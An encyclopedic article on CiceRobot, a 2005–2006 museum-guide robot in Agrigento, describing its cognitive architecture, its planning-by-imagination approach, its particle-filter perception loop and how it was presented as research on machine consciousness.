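# CiceRobot: a museum-guide robot built to study machine self-consciousness

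## What CiceRobot was and where it worked

CiceRobot was a wheeled robot that guided visitors through the Regional Archaeological Museum of Agrigento, in Sicily, in 2005 and 2006. Antonio Chella's robotics laboratory at the University of Palermo developed it and used it to test a cognitive architecture, a design that links perception, memory, reasoning and action. In this design, the robot carries a three-dimensional model of the museum and of itself. It can simulate an action in the model before it moves, and compare its camera image with the one the model predicts. Chella and his co-authors presented the work as a contribution to machine consciousness, a field whose researchers model conscious functions in artificial systems or try to build conscious systems.

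Chella wrote an early paper on the robot with Salvatore Gaglio, also of Palermo, and Marcello Frixione of the University of Salerno. It appeared in the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2005), published by AISB, a British learned society for artificial intelligence. The three had been publishing since 1997 on an architecture for robot vision, which CiceRobot inherited. The practical work involved more people, and *Experiences with CiceRobot, a Museum Guide Cognitive Robot* (2005), by Macaluso, Ardizzone and colleagues, has ten authors. *Strategie robotiche ed informatiche per la fruizione museale* (2014), by Cigola, Gallozzi and colleagues, credits the robot jointly to Palermo's computer engineering department and to ICAR, an institute of Italy's National Research Council.

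Chella and Macaluso (2007) say in *A Cognitive Robot Architecture Based on 3D Simulator of Robot and Environment* that they chose a museum because guiding a tour requires perception, self-perception, planning and interaction with people all at once. The job also splits into subtasks that run in parallel, and a museum changes unpredictably as people move through it. They add that the task suits the study of phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, but they do not explain what result in the museum would count for or against a robot having it.

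Before CiceRobot, *Experiences with an Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot* (Burgard, Cremers and colleagues, 1999) described a robot guide that found its position, built maps, avoided collisions and dealt with visitors, all without changes to the building. Chella and Macaluso cite that work as their precedent for the task. The Palermo group's contribution was the robot's internal model and what they took it to mean for consciousness.

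### Machine consciousness in 2005

Chella, Frixione and Gaglio presented their paper in April 2005 at the University of Hertfordshire. The symposium's chairs, Ron Chrisley, Rob Clowes and Steve Torrance, opened the AISB volume with a survey of the field, which had held six meetings since 2001. They said the field aimed to create artefacts with mental characteristics that people usually associate with consciousness, such as awareness, emotion and imagination, and to model those characteristics of natural minds in robots and other embodied systems.

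Torrance adapted a related distinction from the philosopher John Searle's contrast between weak and strong AI. In weak machine consciousness, researchers only model conscious states in an artificial system, without trying to reproduce consciousness, while in strong machine consciousness they aim to build systems that have experiences of their own.

The strong programme faced opposition from two sides. Dualists argued that no physical account of consciousness could be complete, while some physicalists defined consciousness in such biological terms that no robot could qualify. Many researchers avoided both objections by taking what the chairs called an engineering approach, in which success meant building a system that did the kinds of things for which a human needs consciousness. The chairs listed candidate features, among them autonomy, attention, planning and the ability to represent one's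 own states. This makes the goal testable, but a machine might do all these things without experiencing anything, and the chairs conceded that philosophical doubts could remain even about a system with every listed feature. They hoped that building and living with such machines might change the concept of consciousness until the doubts no longer seemed compelling.

CiceRobot does not fit clearly into either position. In 2005 Chella, Frixione and Gaglio wrote that their architecture had "all the means for artificial consciousness", and they named the part of the software in which they thought the robot's consciousness arose. Their standard was Igor Aleksander and Barry Dunmall's set of axioms for minimally conscious agents, which is a list of capacities. *In Search of Computational Correlates of Artificial Qualia* (Chella and Gaglio, 2009) was more guarded. It used "artificial qualia" as a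 partly metaphorical name for robot states that play the role of experience and did not assume that the robot truly experienced them, which is much closer to the weak position.

### The robot, the test periods and the halls

CiceRobot was built on an RWI B21, a commercial wheeled research platform, with sonar, a laser rangefinder and a video camera on a pan-tilt mount. The AISB paper describes the camera unit as a stereo head, while Chella and Macaluso mention a single camera. The robot was about 1.5 metres tall, according to wcox (2006), in *Cicerobot Gives Museum Tours*, a post on a robotics retailer's community site. Cigola and colleagues also mention a keyboard, a monitor and an internet link through which people outside the museum could make a virtual visit or steer the robot.

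The group ran two sessions of experiments in the museum, the first from January to June 2005 and the second from March to July 2006. In the first session, the robot used an earlier version of the architecture, which planned in a geometric space of shapes and movements. The version used in the second session centred on a 3D simulator of the robot and its surroundings, which corrected the robot's estimate of its position by comparing expected with actual camera images. Results from one session therefore may not apply to the other. For the first session, Chella and Macaluso refer readers to two 2005 papers, one of them the Hertfordshire paper. That paper came out in April, more than two months before the session ended, so it can only draw on the early part.

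The papers also name the hall differently. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio printed a map of the "Telamone" Hall in 2005, while Chella and Macaluso placed the tours in the "Sala Giove". These are probably the same room, though neither paper states this. The museum's best-known exhibit is a telamon, a colossal stone figure from the Temple of Olympian Zeus, and *Giove* is Italian for Jupiter, the Roman Zeus. A hall that holds the figure could be named after either the telamon or the god.

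CiceRobot also worked outside Agrigento. The 2005 plan included tours of the group's own department in Palermo. *Verso Una Palermo per Tutti*, a later proposal by Chella, Sorbello and colleagues for robots that would help disabled visitors, mentions that CiceRobot also worked in the university's botanical garden.

### How a tour ran

Chella, Frixione and Gaglio give the fullest description of the robot at work. A user carried a hand-held computer with a GPS receiver and sent the robot a request. In their example, the request was to find a photograph of a particular museum object and then come to the user. The robot's knowledge base received the request as a query, along with the user's coordinates. GPS usually works poorly indoors, and the paper does not explain how well it worked here. The robot drew up a rough plan, simulated it in its internal model, and changed any step that failed there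 before setting off.

When someone stepped into the moving robot's path, it stopped and began to turn right, then continued its tour if the person kept walking. If people were standing at its destination, it could go instead to another place that had a copy of the object. After finishing, it went to the user. The three authors report that the robot behaved the same way in the museum, and they illustrate this with camera images and a 3D model of the hall. They also acknowledge that the scene reconstruction their design required could work in real time only with a few slow-moving objects, a serious limitation in a hall full of visitors.

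There is less detail about how the tour adapted to its audience. The abstract of the ten-author paper from 2005 concerns the robot's understanding of its environment and mentions guided tours only as the test. In the abstract of *CiceRobot*, published in the journal *Industrial Robot*, Chella, Liotta and Macaluso (2007) wrote that the robot could customise the tour to visitors' preferences by interacting with them, and that the experiments produced a "full functional robotic museum guide". Chella had made a similar claim to the press in March 2006, when wcox quoted him as saying that the robot could plan tours to suit individual visitors. None of these statements specifies which preferences a visitor could express or how much the route changed in response.

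Neither the Hertfordshire paper nor Chella and Macaluso report how many tours the robot gave, how many visitors followed it, how often it failed or needed rescuing, or whether anyone enjoyed the tour or learned from it. The abstracts of the ten-author paper and the *Industrial Robot* article mention experimental results but give no numbers. The measurement Chella and Macaluso report is of navigation and did not involve visitors. It compares the robot's path under the full architecture with its path when it relied on wheel movements alone.

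### The publications from 2005 to 2009

The papers fall roughly into engineering and consciousness research, though the two groups often share material. In April 2005, Chella, Frixione and Gaglio introduced planning by imagination, in which the robot simulates actions before carrying them out. The ten-author paper followed in the proceedings of the Italian AI association's conference. It described how the architecture connects perception and action to symbolic knowledge, and used the guided tours to test it. In the autumn, Chella, Liotta and Macaluso presented *Cicerobot, a cognitive robot for museum tours* (2005) at a robotics conference in Cambridge, in the United States.

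The busiest year was 2007. Chella and Macaluso described the 3D simulator and the navigation test, and the *Industrial Robot* article covered interaction and custom tours. In November the group presented two papers at a symposium on AI and consciousness in Arlington, Virginia. In *Machine Consciousness in CiceRobot, A Museum Guide Robot*, Macaluso and Chella (2007) proposed the comparison of expected and actual images as a model of perceptual awareness. In *A Cognitive Approach to Robot Self-Consciousness*, Chella and Gaglio (2007) discussed the robot's perception of its own inner states. The paper on artificial qualia, presented at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, added an "iconic area", a part of the architecture that turns the 3D model into a flat image to compare with the camera's. Chella and Macaluso (2009) described the comparison process in *The Perception Loop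 in CiceRobot, a Museum Guide Robot*, published in the journal *Neurocomputing*.

The papers' vocabulary varied with their audience. The Hertfordshire paper ends with the claim that the architecture covers the main capacities of a "conscious agent": representing itself and the world, imagining how things might develop, paying attention, and planning. The abstract in *Industrial Robot* has almost the same sentence, with "intelligent agent" in place of "conscious agent". Similarly, the Arlington paper puts a process under the heading of machine consciousness, and the *Neurocomputing* abstract describes the same process as a model of robot perception, without mentioning consciousness. An engineer could accept the second version in each pair without taking a view on the first. Calling the software "conscious" is an interpretation that a theory of consciousness has to justify, because the robot's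 performance in the museum is the same under either description.

Journalists showed no interest in the project's work on machine consciousness. Corriere della Sera's *Alla reception?* (2006), an article about Japanese receptionist robots, ended with a few lines on CiceRobot as a Sicilian example. Gizmodo's *Robot Guides Museum Visitors, Crushes Heads* turned a news agency item into a joke about killer robots. Neither article mentions consciousness or gives visitor numbers.

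### A later guide robot and its visitors

A trial in Genoa is one example of how a museum-guide robot can be evaluated with visitors. *Next-Gen Museum Guides* (Garello, Cocchella and colleagues, 2025) names CiceRobot among the early systems that pioneered mobile robots as guides. The team's own robot, Alter-Ego, has two arms and a humanlike upper body, navigates by laser and answers spoken questions with a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They tested it at the Galata Museo del Mare, a maritime museum. *Alter-ego welcomes and accompanies visitors at Galata Museo del Mare* (2024), published by RAISE, the programme that supported the work, reports a public run there in October 2024. A second paper on the trial, *One Robot, Many Minds* (Garello, Cocchella and colleagues, 2025), describes a pilot with passing visitors, perhaps the same run. These visitors often arrived tired and spoke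 too many languages for consistent data, so the team recruited 34 Italian speakers for the main experiment.

Half of the 34 participants knew in advance that they would meet a robot. All 34 filled in questionnaires before and after the tour, which covered two compulsory areas and up to five more. The average visit lasted 19.2 minutes and covered 5.69 areas. Participants asked a mean of 7.29 questions and got a satisfactory answer to 3.71 of them. The rate of comprehension failures per visitor reached 33% in the two loudest areas and was about 6% in a quiet one. On a seven-point scale, people felt closer to the robot after the tour (3.03, up from 2.26) but thought it slightly less competent (5.39, down from 5.66). Enjoyment averaged 5.44 out of 7 among those who had expected the robot and 5.92 among those who had not.

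These figures come from a small, recruited sample, and most of the measures are self-reports. The two papers give different standard deviations for the length of a visit, 18.5 minutes in one and 7.27 in the other. The second also states that every session ran as intended, although the first records two tours that ended by accident when the robot misread a phrase, one participant who gave up, and three incomplete transcripts after lost connections or flat batteries. Readers can at least take these recorded failures into account. The 2005 and 2007 papers that describe CiceRobot's operation in detail contain no comparable data, so they cannot show whether its internal model made any difference to the visitors it guided.

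## How the robot represented a scene and planned its actions

In its first test period, in 2005, CiceRobot ran software with three parts. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio called these parts "areas", by analogy with those of the cerebral cortex, in *Planning by imagination in Cicerobot, a robot for museum tours*. The subconceptual area turned sensor data into three-dimensional shapes. The conceptual area stored the shapes as points in a geometric space, and the linguistic area held concepts and facts in a logical language. The areas ran at the same time, and information could pass in both directions between the sensors and the symbols.

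The conceptual area was the group's main addition to earlier designs. In the abstract of *Understanding dynamic scenes*, Chella, Frixione and Gaglio (2000) wrote that a link was missing between uncategorised data and symbolic knowledge, and they used the conceptual area to provide it. Without this link, a vision program may recover the outline of a column but be unable to identify it as one, and a reasoning program that uses the symbol "Column" may be unable to find a column in an image.

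### From sensor data to shapes

Chella, Frixione and Gaglio describe in general terms how a vision system gets from an image to shapes in *Conceptual Spaces for Computer Vision Representations*. Low-level vision algorithms extract contours, edges and textures from the camera's grid of pixels, and further processing combines these into simple solids. At this stage the system has no categories, so it may have registered an upright, rounded solid at a certain position but not yet classified it as a column.

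The 2005 paper does not specify which algorithms CiceRobot used for this, but it mentions that the robot started with a good deal of prior information, including a 3D map of its surroundings. The robot could therefore get walls and doors from the map and use its sensors to find people and displaced objects.

The solids are superquadrics, a family of shapes that the computer graphics researcher Alan Barr named in 1981. By changing two exponents, a programmer can turn the same formula into a box, a cylinder or an egg. In *Superquadrics and Their Geometric Properties*, a chapter of their 2000 textbook, Aleš Jaklič, Aleš Leonardis and Franc Solina give the surface as:

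x = a₁ (cos η)^ε₁ (cos ω)^ε₂

y = a₂ (cos η)^ε₁ (sin ω)^ε₂

z = a₃ (sin η)^ε₁

The angles η and ω work like latitude and longitude, and together they cover the whole surface. a₁, a₂ and a₃ set the half-length of the shape along each axis. The exponents ε₁ and ε₂, called form factors, set the vertical and horizontal profiles, respectively. (Where a sine or cosine is negative, the formula raises its absolute value to the power and then restores the sign.) The shape is an ellipsoid when both form factors are 1, almost a box when both are near 0, and a cylinder when ε₁ is near 0 and ε₂ is 1.

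The same surface has an implicit equation, which is useful for detecting collisions:

F = ((x/a₁)^(2/ε₂) + (y/a₂)^(2/ε₂))^(ε₂/ε₁) + (z/a₃)^(2/ε₁)

A point lies inside the shape if F is less than 1, on its surface if F equals 1, and outside if F is greater. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a box-like table is 1.6 metres long and 0.8 metres wide, with both form factors at 0.1. At the table's mid-height, a point 0.7 metres along from the centre and 0.3 metres across gives F ≈ 0.07, so a robot that passed through it would hit the table. Moving the point to 0.9 metres along gives F ≈ 10.5, which puts it outside the table. The 2005 paper does not describe CiceRobot's own collision test, but a geometric model makes this kind of check possible with little computation.

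### Knoxels and the conceptual space

The equations above describe a shape centred on its own axes, using three numbers for size and two for form. To place it in a room, the system needs three more for position and three for orientation, so one static shape takes eleven numbers. The Palermo group treated these numbers as the coordinates of a single point, which they called a knoxel by analogy with "pixel" (in the 2005 paper, "c-knoxel").

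The knoxels lie in a conceptual space, an idea the group took from the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. Its axes are measurable qualities, and the distance between two points measures how different two things are. In the computer-vision paper, Chella and colleagues define this distance as a weighted sum of the difference in shape and the difference in position and orientation. The distance between two identical columns at opposite ends of a hall is zero if only shape counts, and it grows as position is given more weight. The designer has to choose the weights and decide how to add metres, angles and pure numbers. The authors list the choice of dimensions and of suitable distance measures among their open problems.

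Concepts are regions of the space. Gärdenfors proposed that natural categories are convex, so if two knoxels are both boxes, every knoxel on the line between them is a box too. The Palermo group reported that a single-layer perceptron, a very simple neural network that separates classes with flat boundaries, could tell boxes, cylinders and spheres apart in their space. This shows that the eleven numbers are enough to distinguish these basic shapes. The group also took it as evidence that the categories were convex, but that inference is weaker because a flat boundary can also separate two irregular clusters.

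Most objects need more than one knoxel. The group's standard example is a hammer, with one knoxel for the handle and another for the head. A chair needs knoxels for its legs, seat and other parts. This representation is adequate for steering around furniture but much less so for a museum's carved figures, because a few smooth solids leave out the detail that makes them interesting.

### How a static shape becomes a moving one

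People move through a museum, so the conceptual space also has to represent motion. The group assumed that viewers perceive a simple movement as a whole rather than as a series of still frames, and wanted a single knoxel to represent both a shape and its movement.

They did this with the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a series of values over time as a constant plus a set of waves of different frequencies. Each of the eleven numbers becomes a function of time, and the system stores the coefficients of its waves instead of one fixed value. Each axis of the static space splits into several axes, one for each harmonic component. For an object at rest, all the wave coefficients are zero and only the constants remain, so the larger space still contains the static one.

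The 2005 paper does not state how many components CiceRobot used, but its diagrams show four axes for each parameter. If, for illustration, those four are a constant and three wave coefficients, one moving shape takes 11 × 4 = 44 numbers, and a swinging hammer, which has two knoxels, takes 88. A wave generally needs two coefficients, one for its strength and one for its timing, so with three waves each parameter would take seven numbers and one moving shape would take 77.

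This representation is compact, but the system has to observe a movement for some time before it can calculate the coefficients. Even a simple motion, such as a visitor walking straight across a hall, needs several components for a good approximation because it is not wave-like.

### Situations, actions and symbols

A situation is a set of knoxels that describes one state of affairs. When the robot moves near an obstacle, for instance, the situation contains one knoxel for the obstacle and another for the robot. Remembered and imagined scenes have the same format. A two-valued label on each knoxel records whether the robot perceived it or only imagined it. Without this label, the planner could treat a simulated result as real.

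An action is a change from one situation to another. Some of the knoxels jump to new positions in the space (a "scattering"), and an instantaneous event marks the boundary between the two situations. The definition covers both what the robot does and what it observes, such as a person crossing the room.

The linguistic area describes the same things in logic. In 2005 it used OpenCyc, the open-source version of Cyc, a very large hand-built collection of everyday knowledge. One component defines general concepts such as Situation and Action, and the other stores facts about the case at hand. In Chella and Gaglio's later entry for the action Avoid, the precondition is a Blocked_path situation, which involves the robot and a blocking object, and the effect is a Free_path situation. For a particular episode, the second component stores the facts that av1 is an instance of Avoid, its precondition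 is bl1, a Blocked_path, and its effect is fr1, a Free_path.

A name such as Blocked_path gets its meaning only from the conceptual area, where it corresponds to a configuration of knoxels with an obstacle in the robot's way. The group calls this connection "anchoring". In the abstract of *Conceptual representations of actions for autonomous robots*, Chella, Gaglio and Pirrone (2001) report using neural networks to map symbols to the conceptual level, in experiments on an RWI-B12, a different model from CiceRobot's B21. The connection also works in the other direction. From one camera view in the museum, the system produced statements that the path was free, that armchairs were in front of the robot and to its right, and that a column was to its left.

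Recognition can start from the symbols as well. The computer-vision paper describes a "focus of attention" that moves through the conceptual space in search of expected parts. When the system finds a knoxel that could be a hammer's handle, it looks for a head because the stored definition of a hammer includes one. If it has often seen hammers beside boxes, it also looks for a box, although no definition connects the two. CiceRobot's planner also based its expectations on stored definitions and learned associations.

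### Planning by imagination

The planner starts from the current situation, p, and a goal, g. The goal is also a situation, for example one in which the robot stands at a particular spot in another room and faces a particular way. The planner then repeats four steps:

1. It generates a set of expected situations that could follow p.
2. It matches each of them to an action that would bring it about and that is geometrically possible from p.
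3. It selects one action, for example the one whose expected result lies at the smallest distance from g.
4. It simulates that action in the conceptual space, treats the result as the new p, and starts again until the plan is complete.

Linguistic expectations come from the knowledge base. If the current situation is a Blocked_path, the entry for Avoid produces the expectation of a Free_path. Associative expectations come from experience through Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between things that occur together. For example, a robot can learn to turn right when somebody points to the right. The authors compare the linguistic mode to conventional deliberate planning and the associative mode to a quick reaction. They also call the first conscious and the second unconscious, but these labels depend on their theory of consciousness.

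Distance to the goal can mislead a planner that uses no other criterion. If the only door out of a room is on the side away from the goal, each step towards the door increases the distance, so a planner that always picks the result nearest the goal will head for the wall. The authors do not discuss this problem. They offer the distance rule as one possible criterion and mention the "emotional valuation" of the expected result as another.

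In *Conceptual Spaces and Robotic Emotions*, Chella explains how such a valuation could work in a guide robot at the university's museum of electrical equipment. A neural network attaches a response, such as pleasure or frustration, to each knoxel, and the response raises or lowers the object's prominence. If people block the way to an exhibit, the robot simulates repeated attempts to get past them. If every simulated attempt fails, the network produces an output called "frustration," which makes the exhibit less prominent and so changes the robot's priorities.

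### The contrast with STRIPS

Chella and colleagues contrasted their method with STRIPS, the planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. STRIPS describes the world in logical statements. It infers from those statements whether an action is possible, and represents the action's effects by adding and deleting statements. For example, a programmer might supply a statement that a doorway is clear, and STRIPS would rely on it when planning to send a robot through. CiceRobot's planner was to inspect the geometry instead, and to represent the effect as the situation that the simulated movement produced.

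The geometric method can find obstacles that nobody has described in words. But it depends on an accurate model, and geometry cannot determine whether a visitor has asked for a tour or whether similar preconditions are met. The authors accept a limit of this kind and claim an advantage only for planning closely tied to perception. Their planner was also closer to a logical planner than the comparison suggests. It looked up preconditions and effects in a symbolic knowledge base and used geometry to test the result.

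Real robots had already used logic-based planning. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) reports that Shakey, a robot of the late 1960s, used explicitly represented knowledge to plan how to move objects between rooms. It also reports that Golog, a logic-based language for describing actions, controlled the high-level behaviour of Rhino, a museum-guide robot of the 1990s. The Palermo group could therefore compare their method with a rival one that had been used for much the same job.

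### The trip from room B to room G

In the 2005 paper's main example, the robot stands in the middle of room B and has to reach a marked position in room G. The example appears before the discussion of Agrigento, so the rooms are probably in the authors' own department. The order of work differs a little from the four steps above. The robot first draws up a complete symbolic plan from rough information about the building, then simulates it in the conceptual space.

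Before the robot moves, the system simulates its route to a door, and the simulated robot runs into the edge of a table. The system classifies this as a Blocked_path, retrieves Avoid, with its expected Free_path, and searches for a way around. It keeps simulating and revising the route until it finds an acceptable one. Meanwhile, the linguistic area records the order, the plan, the difficulty and the correction as a series of statements.

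After setting off, the robot has to avoid a person who was not in the simulation. When it later finds its destination occupied, it returns to simulation and repeatedly tries to enter the space in its model before revising its plan, for example by going to another copy of the object.

The table episode is the best evidence for planning by imagination. A rough symbolic plan missed the table, and a geometric simulation found it before the robot could hit it. The simulation could do this only because the internal model already contained the table, so the episode shows good use of stored knowledge rather than discovery of something new. An ordinary path planner with a collision check and the same map should also have found the table.

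The encounter with the person is weaker evidence, because stopping for an obstacle and steering around it is standard behaviour for a mobile robot and requires no imagination. The occupied destination is more interesting, because the robot has to find another way to meet the request. But the authors do not report how it decided that further attempts were useless, or how often it found a workable alternative.

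The demonstrations show that the parts worked in sequence at least once. They do not show that the method was reliable, because the paper does not give the number of trials or a success rate. They also do not show that imagination was better than the alternatives. Testing that would require running both this system and a conventional planner on identical trips, with the same map and obstacle avoidance, and counting each system's arrivals, collisions and delays.

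### The limits of real-time reconstruction

The robot's designers wrote that the state of computer vision and graphics in 2005 limited their design to simple scenes with a few slow-moving objects. The design requires the robot to reconstruct the changing scene in 3D and render a flat image from that reconstruction, both in real time. In a group of visitors, people overlap in the camera's view and change direction, and representing each person takes one or more shapes with dozens of coefficients.

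The problem limits planning as much as perception, because if reconstruction falls behind, the planner simulates its actions in an outdated scene. The robot can take walls and furniture from its map, so the method should work best when the hall is almost empty and there are few visitors to guide.

*Imagination and Abstraction of Sensorimotor Flow* (Stening, Jacobsson and Ziemke, 2005), a paper in the same proceedings, reviewed other robots that learned to predict their own sensor readings and could then run on those predictions alone. Those robots had succeeded only in fairly simple environments, such as a square course with four identical corridors. CiceRobot worked in a much richer environment, but its designers had supplied much of its internal model of the world in advance.

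### Planning in the 2006 simulator

For the second test period, in 2006, Chella and Macaluso moved planning into a 3D simulator of the museum and the robot. The simulator takes the robot's current perception (3D information about its position and surroundings) and a possible motor command, and calculates the perception to expect at the next moment. The planner compares these expected perceptions with the goal, chooses a command, simulates it and continues from the result. Chella and Macaluso kept the two kinds of expectation and the contrast with STRIPS, describing them in almost the same words as in 2005.

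Each imagined step now corresponded to a motor command, so the plan was closer to what the robot could carry out. The simulator's position correction also let a plan start from roughly the right place. Chella and Macaluso's description of the architecture does not mention knoxels, superquadrics or the conceptual space. Chella and Gaglio reintroduced knoxels in 2009 as the source of the expected images.

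A separate controller was now explicitly responsible for avoiding people. It used standard reactive behaviours, including avoiding fixed and moving obstacles, searching for free space and following paths. A robot with such a controller can complete a tour without imagining anything, so a successful tour does not show that the planner contributed. The published navigation test does not isolate the effect of planning either, since better position tracking alone could explain why the robot's paths differed with and without the full architecture.

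## How the robot compared what it saw with what it expected

Planning in the 2006 simulator was useful only if the simulated robot's position matched the real robot's. The Palermo group kept the two aligned with a perception loop that used the mismatch between expected and actual camera images to correct the simulated robot's position. Chella and Macaluso based the loop on ideas from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, Gärdenfors and the philosopher Rick Grush.

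### Sensation, perception and simulation

Humphrey distinguishes sensations from perceptions. Sensations are the body's active responses to stimuli and concern "what is happening to me", while perceptions are mental representations of "what is happening out there". He treats them as separate channels, but they can interact. A person who perceives a vase might translate the perception back into the sensations such a vase would cause, then compare these with the actual stimuli. A mismatch would reveal a mistake in the perception. Chella and Macaluso liken this to "echoing back to source", the practice of returning a message to its sender to check it for errors.

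For Gärdenfors, sensations are immediate impressions, and an internal simulator turns them into perceptions by filling in gaps and adding information. Someone who looks at an armchair from the front receives no light from its back but still perceives a whole chair.

Grush's theory is the closest to an engineering design. It concerns a controller, such as the brain, that sends commands to a body. An "emulator" receives a copy of each command and predicts the feedback that the body will produce. In Grush's simplest version, the controller uses the predicted feedback in place of the real feedback, so nothing corrects the emulator if it is wrong. A more advanced version borrows the correction step of the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements:

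new estimate = predicted estimate + K × (measured signal − expected signal)

The factor K, called the Kalman gain, sets how strongly sensory input can correct the emulator. When K is near zero, the emulator runs almost entirely on its own predictions. The expected signal is the same kind of signal as sensory input, but the emulator's internal variables can include things no sensor registers, such as the forces at work in a scene. Chella and Macaluso treat the expected signal as sensation and the internal variables as perception.

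Chella and Macaluso's use of "sensation" only loosely matches Humphrey's. For Humphrey, a sensation is something a body does in response to a stimulus, whereas Chella and Macaluso count a grid of pixels from a camera as a sensation because it depends on the robot's viewpoint.

Other researchers had already built machines with internal simulators. Chella and Macaluso mention Bartlett Mel's MURPHY, in which a neural network controlled a robot arm and could plan movements offline. They also mention a system by Owen Holland and Rod Goodman that let a miniature Khepera robot anticipate its perceptions in a simplified tabletop environment. CiceRobot applied the idea to a much larger robot in a public building.

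### The signals in the loop

The loop starts when the controller issues a motor command. The robot's motors carry out the command, and its camera returns an image. A copy of the command goes to the simulator, which moves a simulated robot through a 3D model of the museum and generates the image that a camera in that position would record. A comparator measures the difference between the two images, and the simulator uses this error to align the simulated robot with the real one. The simulator also sends the controller 3D information about the robot's position and surroundings, which the controller uses to adjust its motor plans.

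As an invented example, suppose M is a command to move one metre towards a column, but a wheel slips and the robot covers only 80 centimetres. The simulated robot has moved the full metre, so the column looks wider in S' than in S. The simulator uses this error to move its robot back.

Chella and Macaluso describe the signals in terms from the vision scientist David Marr. S and S' are viewer-centred, because they show the scene from where the robot stands. The simulator's model is object-centred, because it records the position and shape of things independently of any viewpoint. They treat S and S' as the robot's sensations and P as its perception. They also identify S' with the robot's experience, which is a claim about consciousness rather than about how the loop works.

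CiceRobot's developers write that any discrepancy between what the robot sees and what it expected calls for a readjustment of its internal model, but the mechanism they describe adjusts only the simulated robot's position. If somebody has moved an armchair, the mechanism can treat the mismatch only as an error in the robot's position.

The robot's descriptions of a scene don't necessarily show that it recognised the objects in them. In Chella and Gaglio's version, once an expected image matches the camera image, the software selects the knoxels that produced the expected image and generates its statements from them. The robot could therefore state that an armchair was in front of it because the stored model had an armchair there, without recognising one in the camera image. If the museum's staff had removed the armchair and the edges of the walls and columns still matched, the robot would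 probably have kept listing it.

Chella, Cossentino and Seidita later described the same loop in *Towards a Methodology for Designing Artificial Conscious Robotic Systems* and conceded that the architecture had no way to work in a fully dynamic environment. Yet Chella and Macaluso had chosen a museum partly because it was dynamic and unpredictable.

### Tracking position with a particle filter

The simulator needs the robot's position to generate the expected image, but the robot is uncertain of its position. A particle filter handles this by testing many possible positions at once. Taiana (2010) points out that, because the method tests hypotheses, it can use a projection model of any complexity to locate objects with a camera. The software only has to calculate what a camera would see from a given position, which is much easier than calculating the position from an image.

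In Chella and Macaluso's description, the simulator starts with a cloud of possible positions and generates an expected image for each. The comparator gives each position a weight according to its error, and the simulator keeps only the positions with the highest weights. When the next motor command arrives, the simulator moves these positions accordingly and generates a new set around them. These steps repeat until the remaining positions form a single moving point.

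Chella and Gaglio refer readers to Chella and Macaluso's *Neurocomputing* article for the mathematics. The equations below are the standard ones for a particle filter, and CiceRobot's may differ in detail. Let xᵢ(t) be the i-th guess at time t, consisting of two coordinates and a heading.

1. Prediction: xᵢ(t) ∼ p(x | xᵢ(t−1), M(t)). The sign ∼ stands for a random draw. Each guess moves as the command dictates, plus some random variation to allow for slipping wheels and other errors.
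2. Weighting: wᵢ(t) = p(S(t) | xᵢ(t)) / Σⱼ p(S(t) | xⱼ(t)). The weight of a guess is the probability of the camera image if the guess were right, divided by the total for all guesses, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Resampling: the filter draws a new set of guesses from the old one, choosing each guess with a probability equal to its weight.

The second step needs a rule that turns an image error into a probability. A common choice is to make p(S | x) proportional to exp(−ε²/2σ²), where σ sets how much error the filter tolerates.

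In this example with invented numbers, a robot is moving along a corridor, and its odometry puts it 5.0 metres from the start. The filter has three equally likely guesses, and σ is 1.

| Guess | Distance from start | Image error ε | exp(−ε²/2) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 m | 3 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| B | 4.5 m | 1 | 0.607 | 0.806 |
| C | 5.0 m | 2 | 0.135 | 0.180 |

The weighted average of the three distances is 4.58 metres, so the filter puts the robot 42 centimetres behind its odometry reading. Guess A will almost certainly disappear at the next step. If the robot then receives a command to move forward one metre, most of the new guesses will lie near 5.5 metres and some near 6.0. A more tolerant filter, with σ at 2, would give B a weight of only 0.49 and keep all three guesses for longer.

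Standard resampling is random, so it occasionally keeps a poor guess about the robot's position. Keeping only the best guesses, as Chella and Macaluso describe, narrows the range of possible positions faster. But it raises the risk that the robot will discard the correct position because of one misleading image, such as one in which a visitor hides a column.

The particle filter does the same job as the Kalman gain in Grush's scheme, but it can represent more kinds of uncertainty. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (2011) explain in *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* that a Kalman filter assumes a single bell-shaped distribution around one best estimate. If two parts of a hall look alike, a particle filter can keep a cluster of guesses in each until a later image shows which part the robot is in.

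Fox and colleagues also distinguish tracking, in which a robot corrects small errors from a roughly known starting position, from global localisation, in which it can find its position from scratch or after somebody has carried it elsewhere. Chella and Macaluso show an initial spread of guesses shrinking to a small cluster, but they do not report whether CiceRobot could recover its position after losing it.

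### Matching vertical edges

CiceRobot's software extracted long vertical edges from the camera image and used the spatial relations between their midpoints to find each edge's counterpart in the simulated image. Comparing the images pixel by pixel would work badly, because the lighting and surfaces of a simulated hall never quite match those of the real one.

The method, elastic template matching, came from Christian Balkenius and Lars Kopp. If the pattern of edges were drawn on a rubber sheet, the error ε would measure how far the sheet has to stretch for the edges to line up. If the gap between two columns is wider in the camera image than in the expected one, the robot is probably closer to them than guessed. Chella and Gaglio describe the weighting slightly differently, as a comparison of how the vertical edges are distributed in the two images.

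Vertical edges suit a wheeled robot because, on a flat floor with a level camera, they stay vertical as the robot moves, while their horizontal spacing changes with its viewpoint. Museum halls have many of them, and visitors add few long, straight edges, although they can block the building's edges from view. Because there are few features to compare, each comparison also takes little computation, which matters because the software has to generate and check an image for every guess.

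But this choice discards colour, texture and most of an object's form. If a statue and a cupboard produced the same vertical edges, the error would be the same for both. The loop could check whether the robot was in the right part of the hall, but not whether it had correctly identified what was there.

### The 2006 navigation test

Chella and Macaluso tested the architecture by comparing two versions of the robot on a museum tour. One used the full system, while the other used the reactive controller and estimated its position from odometry alone. They published a plot of each path and a graph of the difference between the paths over time.

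The two paths were almost the same at the beginning, but the odometry path soon diverged. In the second part of the tour, when the robot turned right to follow a corridor back to its base, the paths came close together again, at around 1200 on the graph's time axis, and then separated. Chella and Macaluso concluded that the architecture let the robot operate "more precisely and in a more satisfactory way".

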